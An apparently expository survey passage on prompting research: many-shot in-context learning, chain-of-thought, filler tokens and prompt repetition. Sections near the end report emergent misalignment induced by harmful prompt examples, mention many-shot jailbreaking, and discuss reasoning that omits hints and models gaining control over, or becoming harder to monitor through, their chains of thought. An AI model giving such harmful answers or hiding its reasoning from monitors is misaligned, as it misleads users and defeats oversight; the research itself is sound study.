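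Shi and colleagues then ran flipped-label tests on Llama models of several sizes, the largest with 70 billion parameters, using five datasets and 16 examples per prompt. The larger models were more accurate with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew. The pattern held for base and chat versions and was at least as strong in the base models. In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each film review. In the final layer, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 mostly attended to the review, while the 70-billion version attended to both. This result fits the theory, though attention to a sentence does not prove that the sentence affects the answer.

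The flipped-label results are weaker support than they seem. The theory treats a wrong label as random noise, but flipping every label creates a consistent rule. A model that adopts this rule has learned what the examples show. It has been misled if the user labeled the examples by mistake, but not if the user wants the labels to have an unusual meaning.

Varying the number of examples can distinguish random noise from a consistent rule. In the formula, random noise does less harm as *M* grows, because the errors average out. When labels were consistently flipped, Krishna Kumar's models generally moved further from the true answers as the number of examples rose from one to eight. Random errors are therefore a better test of the theory than complete flipping, especially in prompts long enough for the errors to cancel.

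## Prompts that contain hundreds of examples

A prompt can hold only as many examples as fit in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The original Llama 2 had a window of about 4,000 tokens. By 2024, Google was testing Gemini 1.5 on up to 10 million. The number of examples that fit also depends on their length. Examples average 27 tokens in Banking-77, a dataset of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories such as "lost or stolen card", so about 150 fit into 4,000 tokens and about 2,900 into 80,000. A worked geometry solution can be 30 times as long, so 80,000 tokens hold only about 100.

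Researchers call prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples "many-shot". Such prompts can cover a task that a few-shot prompt can only hint at. Five examples show at most five of the 77 banking categories. If all categories are equally common and someone picks *k* examples at random, the chance that they include the category a new question belongs to is

1 − (76/77)^*k*

A prompt with five examples includes at least one case of 6% of the categories, compared with 73% for 100 examples and 99.9% for 500. With only five, the model has to guess what most categories mean.

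### The first results, from 2024

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds of examples for tasks including translation, mathematics, science questions and reasoning puzzles. According to *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025), the model did better with many examples than with few on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles. On some tasks the results approached those of specialised systems, but the longest prompt did not always give the best results.

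Few people have hundreds of worked solutions available, so Agarwal and colleagues tried two substitutes. In "reinforced" in-context learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the prompt includes only those that reach the right answer. In the "unsupervised" version, the prompt contains questions without answers. Questions alone could help if examples mainly show the model which task the user wants.

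*From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reran the reinforced version on Gemini 1.5 Pro with 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, drawing examples from 75 questions per task. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| What the examples contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions and correct answers only | 74.2 |
| The model's own reasoning and answers, right or wrong | 74.1 |
| Reasoning the model wrote after seeing the correct answer | 78.7 |
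| The model's own reasoning, only where its answer was right | 79.6 |

Removing the wrong solutions added 5.5 points, even though it left fewer examples. However, nearly half of the gain over plain questions and answers came from one task, completing sequences of brackets, where accuracy rose from 16.8% to 55.5%.

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) studied smaller models, mostly on sorting short texts into categories. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, adapted to a context of 80,000 tokens, by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets.

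Another experiment tested whether the model combines the examples into a general rule or looks up the relevant ones. Each example could draw only on others in the same block of neighboring examples, while the final question could still draw on all of them. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its normal accuracy on Banking-77. This suggests that it mostly looks up relevant examples, since it had little chance to combine distant ones beforehand. With blocks of fewer than ten, accuracy fell almost to zero, so each example still needs some others for context.

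Models may also find it easier to look up relevant examples in a prompt than to learn from all of them. *AdapShot* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which models could handle prompts of 64,000 tokens when similar examples were enough to answer the question, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens when they had to learn from every example.

Early evidence from very large models was less impressive. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 between 50 and 3,000 examples of a classification task with 151 categories. Accuracy rose at first but soon levelled off, and at least part of the gain came from the models producing fewer labels outside those categories.

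### Where accuracy stops rising

Honda and colleagues repeated the reasoning tests on GPT-4.1, a newer model. On eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks, accuracy rose from 87.1% with eight examples to 91.0% with 100 or 150. They chose these tasks because a trial run showed a gain of more than one point, so the average overstates the benefit for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole. On two mathematics tests and GPQA, the graduate-level science test, adding examples did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, partly because GPT-4.1 more often failed to use the required answer format.

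When a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro took these three tests with hundreds of examples instead of eight, its score fell from 86.3% to 82.3% on one of the mathematics tests and barely changed on the other two. Honda and colleagues suspect that recent models have already learned this material, so a few examples are enough. If so, the gain from many examples shrinks as models improve, at least on general knowledge and skills.

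Translation into rare languages is a good test of that explanation, because models are trained on little text in these languages. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) tested four models on ten such languages, including Efik, Ladin and Tamazight. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score for translation from English. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a reference translation.

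| Examples in the prompt | Chosen at random | Chosen for similarity to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

With randomly chosen examples, the score rises by roughly one point each time the number of examples doubles. For Oro, a Nigerian language, the score rose from 23.3 with five examples to 42.9 with 1,000. Scores for translation into English rose much less. The two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, sometimes failed at 500 or 1,000 examples, partly because their context windows were too short.

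A model with a long context window cannot always use all of it. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) tested two models on Javanese and Sundanese. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and windows of a million tokens. The benefit levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples. Quality dropped at some point after the examples filled half of the window, and in some set-ups the Qwen model did no better than with no examples. Its answers also became much longer, a sign that it was no longer processing the prompt normally. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall on other tasks, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. A 14-billion-parameter model held up better than a 7-billion-parameter one.

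The benefit of adding examples also depends on how a model was trained. On prediction tasks with tables of data, going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 4.7% and o3-mini's by only 1.8%, and o3-mini got worse after 64 examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports these figures and describes a model that improved by more than 15% over the same range after extra training on such prompts.

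The effect of training is clearest when the examples contain worked reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put up to 128 such examples in the prompt. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and no reasoning training, could get worse as they added mathematics examples. Reasoning models improved, including Qwen3 with only 8 billion parameters, so size can't determine whether a model benefits. When the number of geometry examples increased from 16 to 128, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's score rose from 66.2% to 73.1%, and its reasoning before each answer became 24% shorter.

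Chung and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode with 128 examples in the prompt, and accuracy on geometry fell to 65.8%. They take this as evidence that the model needs to reason to use the examples. But switching off reasoning would probably also lower the score with no examples in the prompt, so the comparison does not show whether the model needs reasoning to use the examples or only to solve the problems.

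### Choosing and ordering the examples

When a prompt has room for only a few examples, a common method is to search a larger collection for those most similar to the question. Bertsch and colleagues did this with BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. On Banking-77, similar examples beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 when it held 1,500. A large random set usually includes something relevant, so searching helps less. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) argues that the context windows in Bertsch and colleagues' study, which were under 100,000 tokens, were still small enough to make searching look more useful than it is.

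Random examples have a practical advantage because a program can process one fixed set and reuse the stored result for every question, whereas searching for examples produces a new prompt for each question.

In the translation tests, searching for similar examples still greatly reduced the number needed. Lu and colleagues got about the same quality from 50 similar examples as from 250 random ones. The two methods performed equally well with 1,000 examples, but this is little evidence about the model, because the collection held only 1,012 sentences and both methods picked nearly all of them.

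When examples include worked reasoning, choosing ones similar to the question can hurt performance. Chung and colleagues found that, across five models, the most similar examples did worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set. Problems that look alike may need different methods, so a similar example can lead the model to use the wrong one.

The effect of order also depends on the task. In tests by Bertsch and colleagues, shuffling the examples changed fewer than half as many predictions with 1,000 examples as with ten, but grouping them by label lowered one Llama 2 model's score by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples. In the reasoning tests by Chung and colleagues, however, random reordering made more difference as the number of examples grew. They gained up to 5.4 points on a mathematics task by arranging 64 examples so that the topic changed gradually.

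Not all rules for few-shot prompts therefore carry over to long prompts. On classification tasks, searching for similar examples and ordering them both matter less, but on reasoning tasks, searching for similar examples can hurt performance and order matters more. Adding examples just because they fit in the context window can also lower accuracy. Wan and colleagues ranked examples by their influence on accuracy and found that, on a task about ambiguous pronouns, the best 20 or so worked almost as well as all 42. On two other tasks, accuracy peaked early and then fell as they added lower-ranked examples.

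Honda and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read all the examples once and summarize the difficult points in a "cheat sheet", which replaced the full set in the prompt, along with two examples to show the format. Prompts with the cheat sheet averaged 90.0% accuracy on the eight puzzle tasks, compared with 91.0% for the full set, and used about a twentieth of the tokens. On one task, the input for the whole test cost $0.07 instead of $1.20. A user can also read and correct a cheat sheet, which is hard to do with 150 examples. It makes sense to compare a few examples, many examples and a summary on a small set of questions before paying for a long prompt.

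### Narrow examples with broad effects

Examples can teach a model more than the task they illustrate. Salim and colleagues found that questions and answers written entirely in Javanese or Sundanese, with no translations, improved translation about as much as some sets of translated sentence pairs. That side effect was useful, but in other cases the model picks up an attitude that the examples share and applies it elsewhere.

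Researchers first saw emergent misalignment after fine-tuning, when models trained on one kind of bad behaviour began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. "Emergent" here refers to the unexpected spread, not to a threshold in model size. Afonin and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) that bad examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any training. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling models to put the context first made the effect stronger.

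Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, reproduced the effect but disputed its cause. The earlier prompts presented harmful answers as the assistant's own and ended where the next answer should begin, so they also prompted the model to continue in the same way. To separate the effect of the harmful content from that of the format, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as examples of the assistant's answers or as extracts from documents. They then asked it unrelated questions, and another model graded the answers.

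On 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime, the model gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sports examples. When the prompt presented the same advice in documents, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4%. For instance, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model that had seen the examples recommended cutting off the person's existing social support. Human raters who did not know which prompt produced each answer confirmed the difference.

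An instruction to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate of misaligned answers from about zero to 54.3% for both subjects. The same instruction with safe documents produced no misaligned answers. The effect therefore requires both harmful content and a cue to imitate it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would also produce this pattern, since a model told to imitate reckless text will give reckless answers.

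The effect was weaker or absent in many models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect than Gemini, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak one when given examples of false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Smaller open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Some leading models were affected and others weren't, so being large neither causes nor prevents the problem. Testing whether size makes it worse would require comparing several sizes of one susceptible model.

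The financial examples affected Gemini most when the prompt contained two to eight of them. The effect weakened in longer prompts because the model refused more often. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, a prompt full of harmful dialogues makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. Eight short examples fit easily into the context windows of early models, so anyone who uses a few-shot prompt with a susceptible model should check what else the examples have in common. A system message, an instruction that takes priority over the user's text, can help. When Liu and colleagues used one to mark the examples as untrusted evidence, the rate of misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to zero, with 105 answers per test. They did not try attacks designed to get around the message.

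## Asking a model to reason step by step

A chain-of-thought prompt makes a model write out its working before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the few-shot form in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The prompt contains a few fully worked problems, and the model continues in the same manner. In the zero-shot form, the user gives no examples and only asks for the steps. Kojima and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) with the words "Let's think step by step".

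The table shows both forms applied to one problem: "A baker makes 120 rolls, sells a quarter of them in the morning and bakes 12 more at noon. In the afternoon, the baker sells a third of the rolls on the shelf. How many are left?" The correct answer is 68. The outputs are invented.

| Prompt | What the user adds | What a model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Give only the number." | 78 |
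| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step." | A quarter of 120 is 30, which leaves 90. With 12 more there are 102. A third of 102 is 34, and 102 − 34 = 68. The answer is 68. |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Solved problems before the question, such as: "Ana has 15 pens, gives away 6 and buys 4. 15 − 6 = 9. 9 + 4 = 13. The answer is 13." | 120 − 30 = 90. 90 + 12 = 102. 102 − 34 = 68. The answer is 68. |

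### Why writing steps helps

Most language models pass each token through a fixed sequence of layers. A layer's calculations for a token can use the results for earlier tokens, but only from lower layers. If a model with *L* layers has to answer immediately, a chain of calculations that each depend on the one before can have at most *L* steps, however long the question is.

Writing raises this limit. Each time the model writes a token, the program feeds it back in at the bottom layer, and the next round of calculations can build on it. After *n* written tokens, the longest possible chain is

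(*n* + 1) × *L*

The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers, so 40 tokens of reasoning raise the limit from 80 sequential steps to 3,280. The online essay *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* describes this gain as more powerful than the ability to do more calculations in parallel.

Each written step is also an opportunity for a mistake. The baker's problem takes five small calculations. If a model gets each one right 98% of the time and never notices its errors, it gets all five right with probability

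0.98⁵ ≈ 90%

Step-by-step reasoning of that quality greatly improves the accuracy of a weaker model that answers 30% of such problems correctly without it, but lowers the accuracy of a stronger model that already answers 95% correctly.

If the program samples at random, the chance of an answer *a* to a question *x* depends on every chain of steps *r* that the model might write:

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *r*)

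A single run follows only one of these chains, while voting over several chains estimates which answer has the highest total.

### Gains in mathematics and logic

The first reported gains were large. Chain-of-thought prompting with eight solved examples raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on grade-school maths from 17.9% to 56.9%. On the same test, Kojima and colleagues raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7% without any examples. In results reported in 2022, smaller models gained little or got worse. Chain-of-thought prompting soon became standard advice for any question that seemed to need reasoning.

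Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested that advice in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without.

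A review of published papers can mislead if researchers mostly publish successes, so Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on grade-school maths and 41.6 on competition maths, while questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. One of the common-sense questions asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and reaching it takes few intermediate steps that a model could write down.

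On MMLU, the 57-subject exam, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Some apparent exceptions contained hidden logic or arithmetic. For example, chain-of-thought helped with questions about moral scenarios, each of which requires two separate judgements and an answer that combines them.

Sprague and colleagues then split the work into planning and execution. For the baker's problem, the plan is the expression (120 × ¾ + 12) × ⅔, and execution means calculating its value. Written steps helped mainly with execution, which fits the idea that they supply sequential computation. But models did even better when they wrote only the plan and a separate program did the calculation. So for the problems where chain-of-thought helps most, a user with a calculator or code interpreter may have a better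 option.

These comparisons also favour chain-of-thought because it uses much more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair test would give both methods the same amount, for instance by combining direct answers to several versions of the prompt. A gain of 0.7 points on tasks outside mathematics and logic would probably disappear in such a test.

### Asking for steps the model already writes

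By 2024, post-training had begun to make it redundant to ask a model to reason step by step. Sprague and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems. From then on, the gain from writing out steps and the gain from asking for them were separate things to measure.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report. They tested eight models, three of them reasoning models, on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, repeating each question 25 times in each condition. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another told it to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", and the default prompt gave neither instruction.

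Among the five models without built-in reasoning, asking for step-by-step reasoning generally raised the average score compared with the direct prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.7. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4, which was not statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues describe the average improvement as small, although 13.5 points is a considerable gain on a difficult test. The main caveat is that the direct prompt prohibited reasoning. Many of the models wrote some steps by default, and asking those models for steps had little effect. The default condition is the relevant comparison for someone who would otherwise just type the question.

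The request also made three of the five models less consistent. Meincke and colleagues counted the questions that each model got right in all 25 attempts. By this measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest reported drop, 17.2 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly. Writing out steps helped with some hard questions but introduced occasional mistakes on questions that the models would otherwise have got right every time.

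This measure is very sensitive to rare errors. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of 25 correct answers in a row is *p*²⁵. At *p* = 99.9% that is 97.5%, and at *p* = 99% it is 77.8%. A drop of less than one point in average accuracy can therefore lower the rate of perfect results by almost 20 points. Someone who asks a question once can ignore the difference, but it matters more to a company that runs the same kind of query thousands of times and cannot check the answers.

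The three reasoning models gained almost nothing from being asked to reason step by step. Scores rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right every time fell by 13.1 points. These models also took 20 to 80% longer to reply, usually an extra 10 to 20 seconds. The models without built-in reasoning took 35 to 600% longer than with the direct prompt, but their scores improved.

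These findings all come from one multiple-choice test. In *QuantumBench*, Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) obtained a somewhat different result with 769 questions on quantum science, most of which require algebra. They tested the effect of asking ten models without built-in reasoning to reason step by step. Many improved a little, but some of the strongest, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Max, improved most clearly, while many older models with low scores barely changed. Meincke and colleagues had concluded that the request was most useful for older or smaller models.

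The two findings are compatible if asking for steps helps only when the model can carry them out and isn't already writing them. An old model may be unable to carry out the steps of a hard problem, while a new one may already write out the steps of an easy problem. Minami and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4.1 gained because it can handle more than a million tokens of context, but an undergraduate physics problem needs only a tiny fraction of that.

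Asking for step-by-step reasoning becomes relevant again when developers switch off a model's built-in reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, gives the default reasoning effort as "none", which makes replies faster. It recommends that developers who keep this setting encourage the model to think or to outline its steps. OpenAI gives no measurements of the benefit, but the advice fits the large gain that Ariel and colleagues found for Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, compared with a baseline that ruled out any working. Whether the request helps a 2026 model can therefore depend on a setting, even when the model's size and training stay the same.

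### Solved examples and what they still add

The few-shot form has lost its advantage in a different way. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on grade-school and competition maths. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, a standard way of marking an answer in mathematical text. Some prompts also contained solved examples, so the comparison measures what examples add when the model is already writing steps.

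On grade-school maths, prompts without examples did best after Cheng and colleagues changed the grading software to read the number in the box. The examples had seemed to help at first because the software took the last number in the output as the answer. If a model put 68 in the box and then added that this was 34 fewer than 102, the software recorded 102 and marked the answer wrong. The examples ended with phrases such as "So the answer is", and models that copied this ending were graded correctly more often.

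They then tried several established ways of choosing the examples and varied how many they used. For strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series, hardly any combination beat the prompt without examples, and those that did on grade-school maths were better by only about 0.2 points. Examples with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than the traditional ones, but they too rarely beat the prompt without examples. One exception was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on competition maths, when it was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions.

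In another test, Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX". The 72-billion-parameter model did as well as before, and sometimes slightly better. It seems unlikely that the model was learning a method of reasoning from such text. They conclude that strong models mostly ignore the examples and follow the instruction.

The examples did improve reasoning in some weaker models, even with correct grading, including the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and the first Qwen. But the newer Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did best without examples, even though it is less than a quarter of the size of Llama 2, so training must matter more here than parameter count. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models learned these patterns of reasoning in pre-training and instruction tuning.

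Including examples in the prompt may make reasoning models perform worse. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it reported that few-shot prompts consistently hurt the model's performance, but published no figures for the comparison. It recommended that users describe the problem and the output format they want instead. One possible cause is that short solutions in the prompt lead to short reasoning. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral, which adopted the simplified reasoning of its examples.

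DeepSeek's warning does not apply to all reasoning models. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3 models improved as the number of solved geometry problems in the prompt rose to 128. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) also reports a large benefit for one reasoning model, but possible harm to two others.

The task was the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. The models had to give the full list of moves without running any code, and each had one attempt at each of 50 puzzles. One prompt gave only the rules and the output format. The chain-of-thought prompt added three solved puzzles that showed the board after every move. A third prompt showed the same three puzzles solved by a simple search, which used the distance between each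 tile and its correct place to choose the next move.

| Model | Puzzles solved: rules only | With chain-of-thought examples | With search examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 4 of 50 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4 | fewer than 4 | fewer than 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The improvement from 4 to 15 is probably real. The other differences are less certain because there were only 50 puzzles, and Gemini's decline was a single puzzle. The clearest sign of harm was that GPT-5-mini, when given either set of examples, much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification.

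GPT-5-Thinking reasons before it answers under all three prompts, so the examples cannot have helped merely by giving it room to write out its reasoning. They showed it how to keep track of the board and choose moves that bring the tiles closer to their places. Strong models already know how to do grade-school maths, so examples have no such method to teach them there, and it is risky to conclude from maths tests that examples no longer help. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the effect of a prompt depends on the model. Their results also suggest that it depends on whether the model already has a good method for the task.

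### Filler text and repeated questions

If part of the benefit of chain-of-thought comes from extra computation, meaningless extra text might provide some of the same benefit. Researchers have tested this by putting "filler tokens", such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer, and forcing models to answer right after them.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained how this could work. The model performs calculations at every token, including filler. If the filler comes after the question, these calculations can use the question, and the model can draw on their results when it produces its answer. Filler before the question cannot help, because tokens have no access to later text. Filler allows more calculations in parallel, while written steps also allow longer chains of dependent calculations. With filler,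 the chain is still limited to *L* steps because the model never writes anything that goes back in at the bottom layer.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports no benefit for the early models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. In December 2025, Greenblatt found that newer models did benefit (*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*). The tests used 907 fairly easy competition problems and a large set of generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each. The prompt contained ten examples with answers but no working, and an instruction to reply with only a number. The table shows the percentage of arithmetic problems answered correctly.

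| Model | Question once | Question ten times | Question once, then numbers up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3 | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |

All the models in the table that scored at least 25% when the prompt stated the question once improved by 8 points or more when the prompt repeated it. None of the lower-scoring models improved significantly. Greenblatt interprets this as a fairly sharp threshold in ability, above which repetition gives a roughly constant benefit. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model to show a measurable effect. Being recent or large is not enough, since neither GPT-5.1 nor DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters,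 benefited.

Filler is less reliable than repetition. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.2's score and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's by more than 21 points. The kind of filler does not seem to matter much, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. Its score on the competition problems rose from 45% to 51% with numbers, 50% with dots and 51% with lorem ipsum (meaningless placeholder text). Greenblatt's results do not rule out that the benefit is limited to arithmetic, which many of the competition problems also involve.

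Repeating the question can also help because each token in a prompt can draw only on the tokens before it. If a list of possible answers comes before the question, the model processes the list without access to the question. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this at Google with seven models and ten versions of various benchmarks. When the models were told not to reason, giving them the whole prompt twice significantly improved the score in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly lowered it. The significance threshold was lenient, but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, roughly half of them losses. The largest gains were on tasks designed to show the effect. When asked for the 25th of 50 names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite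 was right 21.3% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.3% with two.

The models that benefited included small and older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so repetition does not always require a very capable model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were tested in both studies but benefited only in Google's, probably because the tasks differed. Finding a name in a list depends on looking in the right place, which a second reading makes easier, while a sum with seven operations requires calculation. The benefit disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy with dots of the same length, which supports the idea that their models gained from rereading rather than extra computation.

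The choice of what to repeat in a prompt also seems to matter. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) tested models on questions about facts and about passages of text and found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt.

When the models wrote out steps, repeating the prompt made almost no difference, with five significant improvements, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues observe that reasoning models often begin by restating the request anyway. Repeating the prompt, like asking for step-by-step reasoning, becomes redundant when a model has learned to do it unprompted.

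### How much models can do without written steps

Filler and repetition are poor substitutes for written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens for reasoning, and 45.2% without written steps. Repetition or filler recovered only about an eighth of the difference. Writing out steps still added about 45 points in one of the best models of late 2025, even though prompting for them had almost stopped helping models that reason by default.

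Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tracked the ability to answer without written reasoning over a longer period. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. For each model, they estimated how long a person would take on tasks that the model had a 50% chance of getting right. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the doubling time is uncertain and could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. For some of the benchmarks, a language model estimated the human times.

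In an earlier study of software tasks in which models could write out their reasoning, the doubling time was 182 days, about half as long. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning. The comparison is rough, since the software tasks differ from the 43 benchmarks, but it suggests that although better models can do more without written steps than earlier models could, they can still do much more with them.

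OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the lower a base model's perplexity after pre-training, the better it reasons without written steps. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, so this ability should keep improving as developers build models with lower loss.

### Whether the written steps show how the model got its answer

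Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A method can raise scores without producing faithful reasoning. For instance, a model may arrive at an answer early and then write a plausible justification, which readers could mistake for an explanation of how it got there.

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), tested faithfulness by cutting a chain of thought short and asking for the answer at that point, or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the steps. Changing the steps often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely did on others. Replacing the steps with dots gave no benefit, which matches the other early results on filler.

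Lanham and colleagues compared the answers that models of different sizes gave with and without chain-of-thought. On most tasks, the steps changed the answer less often in larger, more capable models, and the researchers concluded that reasoning becomes less faithful as models grow. On addition problems, the steps also mattered less when the model was larger or the problem was easier.

This measure is related to the gain. Suppose that writing steps corrects 12% of a model's answers, spoils 2% and replaces one wrong answer with another in 3% of cases. The gain is 12 − 2 = 10 points, and the answer changes in 12 + 2 + 3 = 17% of cases. If a larger model can solve most of the problems without steps, both figures will fall. The drop shows that the model no longer needs the steps, but they could still be an accurate account of what it calculates internally, just as a pupil who can do the baker's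 problem mentally may write the same working as one who can't.

Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used a more direct test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is A. If a model chose A with the hint but not without it, the hint had presumably influenced the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

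A model can follow a hint without a long calculation, so these tests provide little evidence about tasks that can't be done without the steps. If a problem needs a longer chain of dependent calculations than the model's layers allow, the model has to write out some of the intermediate results, though possibly in a form a reader would not recognise. This is one reason safety researchers still find written reasoning useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that monitoring misses some cases and that changes in how developers build models could make it less effective.

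Some of those changes have since happened. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything there. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

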